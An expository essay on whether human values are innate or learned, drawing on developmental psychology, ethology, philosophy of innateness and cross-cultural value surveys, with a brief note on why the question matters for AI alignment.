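# Innate and learned human values: how to give a mechanistic account, and how to judge one

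## The question, the two camps and what an answer must contain

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, such as fairness or the welfare of a friend. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about where they come from. Nativists hold that some values are products of natural selection, which people develop without needing to learn them. Their opponents hold that people inherit a few simple drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and learn nearly everything else they care about. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, have recently taken up the same dispute.

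A woman hears over the telephone that her friend is in pain from a kidney stone. She feels bad and wants the pain to stop, for her friend's sake and not her own. Much of her reaction depends on things she had to learn, including who this friend is, what the words mean and what a kidney stone does to a person. The question is what was in her before she learned any of this.

The evidence from small children is mixed. *Empathy is not in our genes*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, reviews experiments in which babies in their first three days of life cried more at the sound of another newborn crying than at equally loud white noise or the cries of an infant chimpanzee. Developmental psychologists call this emotional contagion, in which one person's feeling sets off the same feeling in another, who need not understand whose feeling it was. Yet *The typical and atypical development of empathy*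 reports that toddlers under three were mostly indifferent to a crying classmate, with only occasional signs of contagion. Newborns may therefore have something that adult concern grows out of, but they do not have the concern itself. Its absence at birth does not by itself favour either camp, because an innate trait can appear late. Sexual desire, for example, arrives with puberty, and few people would say that adolescents learn it.

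### Values, drives, desires and rewards

A *value*, here, is something a person cares about for its own sake. Most people want money chiefly for what it buys. In *On the origin of the reward function*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2025) describes this as the distinction between means and ends, and the dispute is about where ends come from. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have tried to define wanting something as an end. Their theory, set out in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, is that to desire a thing intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. If they are right, explaining what values are requires explaining how brains learn.

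An *innate drive* is a genetically specified tendency of the brain to treat some state, such as pain or company, as good or bad. "Innate" means not acquired by learning, though an innate trait may need a suitable environment to develop and can later change with experience. Some critics think the word is too vague to use at all. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, reserves the term "innate drive" for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and guesses in *Social drives 1* (2025) that humans have dozens of them. He warns that they can be hard to describe, because a circuit that responds to hormones may not match any everyday concept.

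A *learned desire* is a particular liking or aim formed by experience. On Byrnes's account, it begins when an idea is active in the mind just before a reward, after which the idea itself seems good. The desire lasts only as long as the idea keeps predicting reward.

Byrnes illustrates why drives and desires need separate names with a list of things he likes. It includes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and he could add 5,000 more items. These likings do not each have their own gene. Genes that affect taste probably help explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty may help explain why he likes the river, though a first kiss on its banks would have made him like it a bit more. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), while describing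 everything an adult likes and desires would take millions or billions.

These figures are rough guesses, but the human genome gives them some support, since it has about 25,000 genes while the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. A short program can generate a very long output, so the gap doesn't prove that everything in the longer description comes from experience. But it does rule out the idea that innate values must be innate likings for particular things. Liking the neighbour, Dani, is still the difficult item on the list. It might come from a drive for company in general, from a drive that makes a friend's happiness pleasant, or from nothing social at all, if Dani just happened to be around when pleasant things occurred.

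In reinforcement learning, an animal or a machine acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high scores and less likely to repeat what led to low ones. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the scores. Some learners also plan ahead, and for these Rigoli distinguishes the reward function from beliefs about what leads to what. Suppose that opening the fridge yields a chocolate bar with probability 0.9, and that the chocolate has a value of 10 and the fridge itself a value of 0. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which the planner can compare with its other options. With a different reward function, the same learner can come to behave quite differently. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes points out that one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the rewards and data it receives. He suggests,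 while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex diverge for much the same reason, since the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

Rigoli and Byrnes mean somewhat different things by "reward", which makes their views look further apart than they are. Rigoli's reward function covers everything a person currently treats as an end, so he can ask how much of it people acquire by learning. Byrnes's reward function produces the signal that drives learning. He attributes this function largely to genes and calls the learned ends "desires". When a hungry mouse eats cheese, Rigoli would call the cheese a reward, whereas Byrnes would use the word for a signal in the mouse's brain as it eats.

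The other technical idea is *learning from scratch*, in which a system begins with no useful content and acquires all of it within a lifetime. Byrnes's examples in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* are an empty flash drive and an artificial neural network whose connections start at random strengths. He believes that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch, and that the rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, does not.

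Learning from scratch is a much weaker claim than the blank slate doctrine, though readers tend to confuse the two. Genes can still fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes would say that even a cortex with 50,000 different inherited learning algorithms learns from scratch. He also imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird experiments until it produces a song that its brainstem recognizes as good. It has learned every note, yet most people would call the song innate, with some justification, because the bird inherited the standard the song had to meet.

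### What the two camps hold

Nativists start from what natural selection is known to have produced. Genes build hands and immune systems through developmental pathways too complex for anyone to write down, and animals reliably respond to predators, mates, offspring and kin. Evolutionary psychologists see no reason why the same process could not also produce concern for others. They don't need the genome to contain a full description of the adult mind, because development can rely on whatever every normal environment supplies.

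Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal give the best-known nativist account of the case of the friend in pain. Heyes rejects their account but states it fairly. According to this account, as parental care became important to early mammals, and cooperation to primates, individuals who responded to distress with distress instead of aggression looked after their young better and picked up warnings of danger sooner. Selection therefore favoured genes for catching the feelings of others. Researchers have since reported emotional contagion in rodents, dogs, birds and elephants. Evidence also comes from young children, who, according to Rigoli, spontaneously help others and seek to bond and collaborate with adults in every culture investigated.

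Heyes thinks that ordinary association can produce emotional contagion. A baby that cries from hunger or pain hears crying while it feels distress, so the sound comes to trigger the feeling. Babies cannot see their own faces, but adults copy their expressions, which lets babies see an expression while feeling the emotion that goes with it. In one study she cites, matching expressions occurred about once a minute while infant and carer were face to face, and in 79 per cent of cases the adult was imitating the baby. Her strongest evidence comes from rodents, which freeze at the sight of another animal receiving an electric shock only if they have had shocks themselves. That result is hard to reconcile with a reaction that is complete before any experience of pain, although a nativist could still suppose that pain switches on an innate mechanism. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences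 in empathy between people, but she denies that anyone has shown that genes cause one person's feeling to match another's.

Even if she is right about contagion, catching a friend's distress is not the same as caring about the friend. A person can relieve the distress they catch by leaving the room, and Byrnes observes that people often look away from suffering for this reason. So a learning-based account also has to explain the motive to help.

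*Against empathy-by-default* quotes at length from a 2023 essay by Beren Millidge, who thinks such a motive can appear without any mechanism made for it. A brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to estimate the value of new ones from their similarity to old ones. "My friend is hurt" is much like "I am hurt", so some of the badness carries over, even in a creature whose innate drives are entirely selfish. Byrnes replies that experience would correct this kind of generalization. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, which looks similar, but only until the first bite. Likewise, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, until its brain registers that no pleasant touch follows. He argues that lasting concern requires a specific evolved mechanism.

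One commenter on Byrnes's essay countered that a child's comfort does depend on the well-being of those around it, so the correction might never come. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their circumstances change, and asked why this one should be permanent. His argument seems sound against accounts that rely only on a resemblance between self and other. It is weaker against accounts in which other people remain a source of reward, such as shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed and which treats values as learned influences on decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives an example in which a friend's smile itself triggers the reward.

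That example also shows how much innate machinery the learning camp accepts. Something in the brain must already respond to a smile as good, or must have learned to through something else it already treated as good. Heyes's crying baby has to feel pain before it can associate anything with it. Rigoli, who studies how people acquire new ends, counts food, water, sexual partners and pain among the innate incentives, and also accepts the evidence for innate social motives and curiosity. Nativists, in turn, do not think that genes specify each synapse or each friendship.

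Researchers still disagree about how much is innate, how specific it is and where in the brain it sits. Humans may have a handful of drives or several dozen. The drive behind concern for a friend may be a general one for warmth and safety, which friends happen to satisfy, or it may respond specifically to another person's distress. The innate content may lie entirely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, or some of it may lie in the cortex. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Byrnes sounds like the learning camp when he holds that the cortex starts with no useful content, but his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a dedicated innate circuit for compassion and spite, which seems closer to the nativist view. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar mixture, in which evolution has probably given the brain many highly specific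 cost functions (rules that score performance) to train different parts of the cortex.

Alignment theorists took up the question because people are an example of intelligent learners who sometimes care about others. If that care depends on particular innate circuits, an AI that learns as the cortex does will not acquire it just by becoming more capable. Byrnes expects such an AI to lack it unless researchers work out how human social instincts operate and persuade developers to build them in. In *Two paths forward*, he calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough. If care instead comes mostly from simple rewards and ordinary experience, designers have less innate circuitry to copy and more reason to study the training.

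### Five demands on a mechanistic account

A mechanistic account of behaviour names the parts of the brain involved, what each does, and how together they produce the behaviour. "People are kind because kindness helped their ancestors to reproduce" may be true, but it isn't a mechanistic account because it doesn't identify any of those parts. Byrnes sets a high standard by asking for readable pseudocode that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and comes with an explanation of how neurons run it. Anyone who proposes such an account of an innate value must do five things.

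1. Say what is fixed. "Humans innately care about others" is too loose to test. "Signs of pain in a familiar person produce an unpleasant state, which lifts when that person recovers" could turn out to be false.

2. Show that it is unlearned. Early appearance is weak evidence by itself, since a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and even a newborn has heard its own crying.

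3. Name what generates and activates it. This means identifying the circuit and the inputs that set it off, and also explaining its silences. Most people feel much less at the pain of an enemy than at the pain of a friend, and an account that predicts equal concern for both has the wrong mechanism.

4. Explain how it reaches learned concepts. An inherited circuit might respond to a scream. The friend's bad news may come as a text message, and nothing in the genome settles in advance which neurons will store the idea of this friend or the meaning of those words. There has to be some route from the learned idea to the innate reaction.

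5. Predict better than a rival based on learning. The fair rival is one that already has hunger, pain, perhaps a liking for company, and a capable learning system. If it forecasts the same behaviour in the same circumstances, the additional innate value explains nothing. The comparison is most useful where the forecasts differ, as they do for an animal that has never felt a shock and now watches another receive one.

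## Stating what "innate" means, and the charge that it is vague

Researchers have used the word "innate" in different senses for well over a century, which makes it hard to say what is fixed and to show that it is unlearned. In 1895 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan collected his colleagues' opinions about instinct, the older word for an innate psychological trait. Darwin thought humans had fewer instincts than other animals, while William James thought they had more and listed about forty, including an instinct of cleanliness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), later authors put the human total anywhere from two to 110. One writer argued that because humans have an instinct of pugnacity, there would always have to be wars.

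The conclusion about war is a more serious problem than the disagreement over numbers. Even if selection had made people pugnacious, it wouldn't follow that they could never stop fighting. Critics of "innate" mostly object to inferences like this one, in which a writer shows that a trait is innate in one sense and then assumes it is innate in another.

### Lehrman's attack on Lorenz

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen revived the study of instinct in Europe around the Second World War. They founded ethology, which treats an animal's behaviour as an evolved characteristic like its skeleton. In their early work, an innate behaviour had a constant form, occurred throughout the species, and developed fully in animals that grew up alone and never practised it. In their deprivation tests, for example, they counted a song as innate if a bird that had never heard its own species sang it correctly the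 following spring. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* adds that Lorenz thought experience could not make such behaviour more flexible, which contradicted nearly everyone who had written on instinct before him.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this theory in 1953. One of his examples was pecking, which seems innate because chicks do it soon after hatching, without training. Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese psychologist, had watched chick embryos develop inside the egg. At first the heartbeat moves the embryo's head. Later the embryo bends its head when touched, begins to open and close its bill as its head nods, and swallows when fluid enters its throat. These movements gradually join into a sequence, so the chick hatches with much of the pecking movement already in place. Lehrman complained that a scientist who had labelled pecking "innate" would have had no reason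 to look inside the egg. Kuo had earlier mocked instinct theory as "finished psychology" for the same reason.

Lehrman also thought that deprivation experiments prove less than Lorenz supposed. They show only that the animal can do without whatever the experimenter withheld. A chick hatched in isolation has still been exposed to its own heartbeat throughout incubation. Tinbergen came to agree, and by 1963 he considered it harmful to research to call behaviours innate. In 1965 Lorenz accepted that no behaviour is innate as a whole, but claimed that some of the information behind it is. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will press on the ground, whereas people get calluses on their palms only by using their hands. The ostrich's skin already fits an environment the bird has not encountered, and Lorenz argued that this fit must come from the genome.

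Kuo's observations show that an apparently ready-made behaviour has a history, which someone has to investigate. They do not show that chicks learn to peck in the ordinary sense, since a heartbeat carries no information about grain. Mallard ducklings are a harder case, because they recognize the adult call of their species better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg. Their calls differ in many ways from the adult's, so the ducklings are not simply memorizing what they will later recognize, but the sound does more for them than warmth or oxygen does. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, use the ducklings to argue that no sharp line separates experience that supplies information from experience that merely supports growth. The same difficulty could arise for a human preference that depends on ordinary contact with a carer, even if the contact teaches nothing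 about the thing preferred.

### Three ideas under one word

In *What is Innateness?*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths (2001) called the concept "irretrievably confused" and recommended replacing it with new, neutral terms. He argued that people who call a trait innate conflate three ideas: *fixity*, that the trait develops in much the same way across a wide range of environments; *typicality*, that normal members of the species share it; and *adaptation*, that it spread because natural selection favoured it.

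A trait can be fixed, typical or an adaptation without being either of the other two. Some diseases caused by a missing gene develop in every environment except one that doctors have arranged to prevent them. Such a disease is fixed, but most people do not have it and selection did not favour it. The belief that water quenches thirst is typical, since practically everyone holds it, but people learn it by drinking, and a specific gene for it seems very unlikely. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows a defensive helmet if it detects chemical traces of predators. The helmet is an adaptation, but its growth depends on the environment and many water fleas never have one.

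Griffiths's *Reconstructing Human Nature* gives a similar example from behaviour. Female brown-headed cowbirds respond to a male's attempts at song with wing strokes and gaping displays, which act as rewards and shape what he sings. The females pick up their own preferences socially, and cowbirds in different regions end up with different dialects. Biologists had assumed that the song was innate, because cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and the young never hear their parents sing. Selection did not have to make the song independent of experience, because young cowbirds reliably grow up to join a flock of cowbirds.

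Griffiths thinks people keep combining these ideas, even though they are easy to separate, because humans everywhere tend to credit each kind of animal with an inner nature. Adults expect a cow raised among pigs to moo, for example. He and two colleagues gave people eight descriptions of birdsong that varied in fixity, typicality and function, and asked how far they agreed that each song was innate. When each person judged all eight, the three features accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in their answers. Fixity counted most, typicality slightly less, and function very little. Each feature had a separate effect, so people would call a song innate because of one alone.

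The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave the same questionnaire to scientists and found that scientific training made no difference to the answers. But few scientists took part, and judging birdsong on a questionnaire is quite different from designing an experiment. People answered more systematically when they could see how the descriptions differed and had to justify their judgments, which suggests that some care can reduce the confusion.

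Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, compare innateness with the everyday idea of heat. Whether something feels hot depends on its temperature, how much heat it holds and how well it conducts, and physics made progress by measuring these separately. The comparison is good, but it does not show whether the separate properties of innate traits tend to occur together.

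Mameli and Bateson looked for a scientific replacement for the everyday idea and found 26 candidate definitions. Some fail because they cover no traits ("determined by genes alone") or every trait ("influenced by genes"). "Present at birth" excludes traits that appear late and includes anything a baby learned in the womb. Eight candidates survived, including appearing reliably at a particular stage of life, being typical of the species, being a genetically based adaptation, resisting environmental change during development, and resisting change afterwards. Mameli and Bateson regard it as an open empirical question whether traits with one of these properties tend to have the others, and they want researchers to keep the properties separate until it is answered. Nicholas Shea thinks the properties do not cluster, while Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks they do among psychological traits.

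Even adaptation, the most popular of the eight, is a poor guide to whether an animal has learned something. Cofnas (2017) defends "innate" as the term scientists use for genetic adaptations, much as Lorenz suggested. But ospreys need long practice to get good at snatching live fish from the surface of the water. Mameli and Bateson imagine a mutation that made some ospreys able or inclined to learn this skill. If those ospreys left more offspring, fishing would be a genetic adaptation that every osprey still had to learn. It would count as innate in Cofnas's sense, so people debating whether humans learn their values would need a different word.

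Whether a trait is innate is also a separate question from whether people can change it. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, calls it a fallacy to equate "innate" with "unalterable". Humans dislike bitter tastes without learning to, yet many come to enjoy coffee and beer. Smiling appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week of life, and social life then modifies it a great deal. Conversely, a young bird has to learn which adults are its parents, but later experience hardly affects its recognition of them. Someone can therefore accept that hostility to strangers is innate and still hope that people can outgrow it, and a learned prejudice may be hard to remove.

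### From "psychologically primitive" to "unlearned"

One response is to restrict the word to minds, which is where philosophers first argued about it. Samuels proposed in 2002 that a mental trait is innate if it is *psychologically primitive*, meaning that psychology uses the trait to explain other things but cannot explain how a person came to have it. Biology or chemistry may still be able to. The most basic ability to learn is an example, since nobody could learn it without already being able to learn. An adult's fear of dentists is not primitive, because psychology can explain it by earlier visits.

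Samuels saw a problem with his own definition. After certain brain injuries, people come to believe that they are dead (Cotard's delusion) or that an impostor has replaced their spouse (Capgras syndrome). The damage causes the belief, and no chain of perceptions or inferences explains it. The belief is therefore primitive under the definition, and so innate, which is absurd. Changes in motives raise the same problem. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, is said to have undergone a major change in personality after an iron rod went through the front of his brain, but any desires he acquired from the injury would not be innate.

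So Samuels added that an innate trait, besides being psychologically primitive, must arise in the course of normal development. This rules out Gage, but the definition now depends on what "normal" means. Mameli and Bateson point out that if it means common, then in a world where everybody took Prozac, the resulting euphoria would be innate. In 2021 J. Brendan Ritchie objected that depression is common among adolescents and often has a biochemical explanation but no psychological one. It therefore seems to meet both of Samuels's conditions, yet no one would call it innate. Ritchie also doubted that anyone can say in a principled way which explanations are psychological. Many researchers explain decisions with models in which activity builds up in a population of neurons until it reaches a threshold. Such a model might belong to psychology or to neuroscience, and it is hard to see why the innateness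 of a trait should depend on which.

Ritchie proposes that "innate" means "not learned". He defines learning broadly, as any process that extracts information from input according to rules, such as association or statistical inference. Carruthers adopts this definition. Both accept that it technically counts delusions caused by brain injury as innate. They do not see this as a problem, because the question of innateness comes up only where learning is a serious possibility, and nobody on either side thinks that people learn such delusions.

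This reply works for delusions, but it isn't quite enough for values. Hormones, illness and injury can all change what a person cares about without teaching them anything. Nativists want to count the change at puberty as innate, but not the change in Gage. *Innateness* describes an imaginary pill that gives anyone who swallows it a new language. The language would be unlearned, but it would come from the pill and not from human development. Anyone who claims that a value is innate therefore has to say which developmental conditions the claim covers, such as an uninjured brain and ordinary care in infancy. This is much easier than giving a general theory of normality.

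Mameli and Bateson had rejected "not learned" as a definition of "innate". They objected that it applies only to minds, which is no drawback in an account of values, and that scientists disagree about what learning is. The second objection has some force. Much of the brain's structure counts as unlearned if learning means testing hypotheses, and as learned if it means any change that perception causes in neurons. Ritchie's definition is much broader than hypothesis testing, but it leaves some cases open, such as whether the ducklings in the egg are extracting information from their own calls. The practical course is to name the kind of learning in question. For example, an experimenter can test the claim "This preference does not depend on having received food from the person", whatever the correct theory of learning turns out to be.

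Another advantage of the plain definition is that it lets typicality, early appearance and a plausible evolutionary function count as evidence that a trait is innate, without making them part of what the word means. Carruthers uses them this way, especially in combination, and the cowbird and the osprey are then cases where some of the evidence would mislead. The definition also allows a value to be only partly learned. Carruthers is mainly interested in learning systems that have unlearned content, including emotional systems that help people take on the values of their culture. For example, a child might learn everything about who her friends are, while the system that makes their welfare matter to her contains something she never learned.

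### Development, mechanism and evolution

Lehrman's charge that the word stops inquiry remains. Kelle Dhein answers it by limiting its scope. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, relies on a distinction that Tinbergen drew in 1963 between four questions a biologist can ask about a behaviour. Applied to a person who comforts a crying friend, they are these:

- *Development*: how did she come to be someone who does this?
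- *Causation*: what in her brain and body produces the behaviour now, and what sets it off?
- *Survival value*: how does, or did, such behaviour help an individual to survive and reproduce?
- *Phylogeny*: from what earlier behaviour did it evolve, and which related species share it?

Lehrman's complaint concerns development. A neuroscientist who studies how an adult toad shoots out its tongue at prey is asking about causation, and can trace the circuit from eye to tongue without knowing how the circuit grew, so treating the behaviour as given does no harm. Dhein also thinks that the untidy collection of properties under the word "instinct" can be useful. A scientist who finds that a behaviour has one of them may guess that it has another and design an experiment to check. This avoids the mistake Lehrman objected to, which was assuming the second property without testing for it.

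A single explanation of behaviour can also combine instinct and learning. Dhein's example is a theory that the American psychologist Wallace Craig published in 1918. Craig proposed that an animal in an appetitive state stays restless until it receives a particular stimulus, and that an animal in an aversive state stays restless until a particular stimulus goes away. The animal learns to bring about these changes more effectively. What ends the restlessness can be innate even when the way the animal achieves it is entirely learned. Byrnes draws much the same distinction between innate drives and learned desires.

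Dhein's defence only partly helps a nativist about values. It protects research on the circuit behind compassion from the charge of ignoring development. But calling compassion *innate* means claiming that people do not learn it, which is a claim about development. Lehrman's demand therefore still applies, and the nativist has to study how compassion develops, including before birth.

Judged by Tinbergen's questions, "evolution selected for it" is an incomplete explanation. It covers survival value and perhaps phylogeny, but not causation, and as the osprey shows, it does not establish that the behaviour is unlearned. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argues that evolution affects what a living person values only through what that person has inherited, so the interesting question is which solution evolution found. He parodies the usual inference with GPT-3, an early language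 model that was bad at parity checking (telling whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones). GPT-3's weakness at this task does not imply that its designers built in machinery to cause it.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory, partly on genetic grounds. He distinguished two ways in which a theory can treat the mind as a blank slate. A *mechanistic* blank slate account holds that genes build brains with little specific content. A *functional* one explains behaviour by upbringing and culture, without considering what the behaviour evolved to do. Miller thought shard theory was only somewhat blank in the mechanistic sense, because it accepts innate rewards, and more so in the functional sense. Evolutionary psychologists start by asking which problem a behaviour solved for the animal's ancestors and how its details help to solve it. Miller worried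 that calling a behaviour "learned" can end that inquiry, much as Lehrman had complained that calling one "innate" ends inquiry into how it develops. He said that psychologists who regarded jealousy as learned missed systematic differences between jealousy over sex and jealousy over resources or affection.

Miller and Turner can both be right, because they are asking different questions. A good functional analysis predicts details that a mechanism will have to reproduce, such as greater concern for relatives than for strangers, and biologists have used such analyses to learn a great deal about animals without knowing the neural circuits involved. But very different mechanisms can serve the same function, including some in which the animal learns most of the behavior. A theory that leaves out function may therefore describe the mechanism correctly but omit the best clues to it.

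### Rewriting "humans innately value fairness"

The sentence "humans innately value fairness" could mean almost any of the things above. "Fairness" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal shares or shares in proportion to work. Suppose the sentence means that humans innately dislike getting less than a partner for the same task. Tinbergen's questions then help to turn it into three claims, each of which could be false.

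The claim about development is that children with ordinary care come to dislike getting a smaller share even if nobody has taught them to divide things equally or rewarded them for protesting. It would count against the claim if the dislike appeared only in children with such teaching or rewards, or if its strength depended simply on how much of them a child had received. Finding the dislike in every culture would not outweigh that evidence, because children everywhere have to divide things with other people.

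The causal claim is that seeing a partner receive more for the same work produces an unpleasant state, which lifts when the shares become equal. The crucial test is to equalize the shares by taking away the partner's surplus, so that the child gains nothing. A child who only wanted more sweets should stay just as unhappy. If the child calms down, then the child cares at least partly about the comparison itself, although spite could produce the same result and would need a separate test.

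The evolutionary claim is that the dislike of unfairness spread because it protected individuals from partners who took more than their share. If so, it should be stronger towards partners one will meet again than towards strangers one will not. Among related species, those that depend on cooperation with non-relatives should show something like it more often than those that do not. The claim starts from a convincing story about why fairness was useful to our ancestors, and these two comparisons could refute the claim.

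None of the three claims implies that adults cannot get over the dislike, or that everyone feels it equally. Some of them can also be true while others are false. If the claims about causation and evolution were true and the one about development were false, the human sense of fairness would be like the osprey's fishing, which selection favoured but each individual has to learn.

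## Choosing which values to explain

Fairness was a convenient example, but a researcher looking for innate values could start with many others. Psychologists have drawn up several lists of what people everywhere supposedly care about. Some lists rest on questionnaires, others on studies of well-being or experiments on animal brains. Whether a list's entries are useful to someone looking for a mechanism depends largely on the kind of evidence behind them.

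### Two lists from questionnaires

Researchers who measure values most often use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires, found it in 34 articles and moral foundations theory, its nearest well-known rival, in 10. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across many situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. This definition is slightly broader than caring about something for its own sake, since a guiding principle such as wealth may be only a means to something else.

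*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how the theory began. Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky used an existing survey, in which people ranked 18 ultimate goals and 18 ways of behaving, to see which items tended to go together. They found they could arrange the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, can motivate the same action, while opposite ones, such as excitement and security, usually conflict. Schwartz divided the circle into 10 values in 1992 and into 19 in 2012.

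Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the 19-value version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, from every inhabited continent. Each participant read 57 one-sentence descriptions of a person's goals and rated how similar that person was to them. The values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order when the answers were pooled. All 49 groups, analyzed separately, matched the pooled pattern along one of the circle's two dimensions. Forty matched it well along the other, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

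The evidence for the individual values was weaker than the evidence for the circle. The three descriptions of humility drew consistent answers in only four groups. Achievement, wealth and power over others were clearly distinct in only about half the groups, until the researchers adjusted the statistical model for the rest. The European Social Survey uses a shorter questionnaire, which separates only seven of the original ten values, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) describes earlier results from China as inconsistent.

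Moral foundations theory covers only judgments of right and wrong, but it is more openly nativist. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that every culture builds its morality on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Supporters later listed criteria for adding a foundation, including evidence that people are innately prepared to acquire it.

Tests of the five-part structure have given conflicting results. The theory's short questionnaire failed a cross-cultural test in Iurino and Saucier's *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion using data from 30 societies, although some questions were better indicators of a foundation in Western countries than elsewhere. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023)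 accepted much of the criticism and used data from 25 populations to write a new questionnaire, which split fairness into equality and proportionality. In their main study, of 3,902 people in 19 countries, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.21. It was slightly below zero in Belgium and 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

The six-part structure fitted the answers reasonably well across the 19 countries, but people in different countries still answered the purity questions too differently for a comparison of their average scores to be safe. The statement that people should treat the human body as a temple contributed most to this problem.

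Dividing fairness in two probably improved the questionnaire, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks each foundation is a separate inherited mechanism. A neuroscientist searching for the fairness mechanism ten years earlier would have been looking for something that the theory's founders now regard as two things.

### Needs and emotional systems

In 1943, Abraham Maslow proposed that innate motives form a hierarchy. Physiological needs come first, then safety, love and belonging, self-esteem, intellectual stimulation, beauty and order, and finally the fulfilment of one's talents. He thought people pursue a higher motive only once they have satisfied the lower ones. He had no cross-cultural survey to support this ordering, and hunger strikers and parents who go without food for their children are exceptions. The evidence Rigoli accepts for innate social motives and curiosity supports part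 of Maslow's list, but not self-esteem or the fulfilment of talents.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have a shorter list: autonomy, competence and relatedness, which roughly mean acting willingly, being effective and feeling close to others. They count something as a basic need if people cannot do well without it. Ryan, Jang and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "universality without uniformity" to mean that all students have the same three needs, though schools and cultures differ in how they meet them. They consider it well established that these needs matter for students across cultures. Howard and Slemp (2026) are more cautious and list universality among the claims that researchers still have to examine with large pooled datasets, because single studies are usually too small to test it.

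One such pooled analysis, *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2025), covers 126,423 people in various cultures. It found a moderate correlation (0.30) between parents' support for a child's autonomy and the child's well-being. Some of this correlation may come from the child's effect on the parents, since a cheerful child gives them less reason to interfere.

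A need in this sense is also not quite a value. Sailors needed vitamin C long before anyone cared about it, and a person who wants no autonomy might likewise flourish with more of it. Supporters of the theory expect people to seek what meets their needs, but measurements of well-being do not test this further claim.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp compared species instead of societies. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, describe how he identified seven emotional systems by electrically stimulating animals' brains, giving the animals drugs and damaging particular brain regions. He wrote the systems' names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (the distress of separation, which he also called SADNESS) and PLAY. He left out social dominance because he thought the evidence for it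 was insufficient and regarded dominance as acquired, whereas power has two places on Schwartz's circle.

Panksepp's list is controversial too. In *Jaak Panksepp*, a note to one of her books, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett calls the seven circuits hypothetical and objects to how readily he invited audiences to see emotions in growling dogs and crying birds. Panksepp (2007) had already answered an earlier critique of hers, arguing that experiments in which researchers intervened in the brain reveal several inherited kinds of feeling, not just a general sense of good or bad. Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to him, still think much more research is needed before anyone can be sure how many distinct feelings there are.

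### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call human values stable may mean that they are the same across cultures, that they last through a person's life, or that they persist when circumstances change. A value can be stable in one of these ways without being stable in the others. Hunger exists in every society and recurs throughout life, but it goes away after a meal. A religious commitment may survive decades of persecution in one country and be unknown in the next.

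The evidence is best for stability across cultures, at least for people's priorities. In the typical group Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, caring for and being dependable towards people close to oneself ranked highest, and power ranked lowest. An earlier survey of 62 countries produced a similar order. Using data from 27 societies, *Family Matters* found that people generally put family bonds first among their social motives and gave finding a mate a fairly low priority. However, Schwartz and Cieciuch could not establish that a given score means the same strength of feeling everywhere. Their data therefore support the claim that most groups rate kindness above power, but not that Finns are kinder than Ghanaians.

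These surveys are little help with stability over a lifetime, because each person answered only once. Schwartz describes values as forming a "relatively enduring" order of importance, but this is part of how he characterizes values, not a finding from following people as they aged. Comparing old and young respondents would not settle the question either, because a woman of 70 who cares more about tradition than her granddaughter does may have grown more traditional or may always have been so. Rigoli argues that experience can greatly change how much an innate incentive is worth to someone, as happens with drug tolerance and chronic pain, but is unlikely to remove its value completely. This is plausible for food and pain, but his reason is that evolution established these incentives because they aided survival, which is a much weaker basis than decades of records on the same people.

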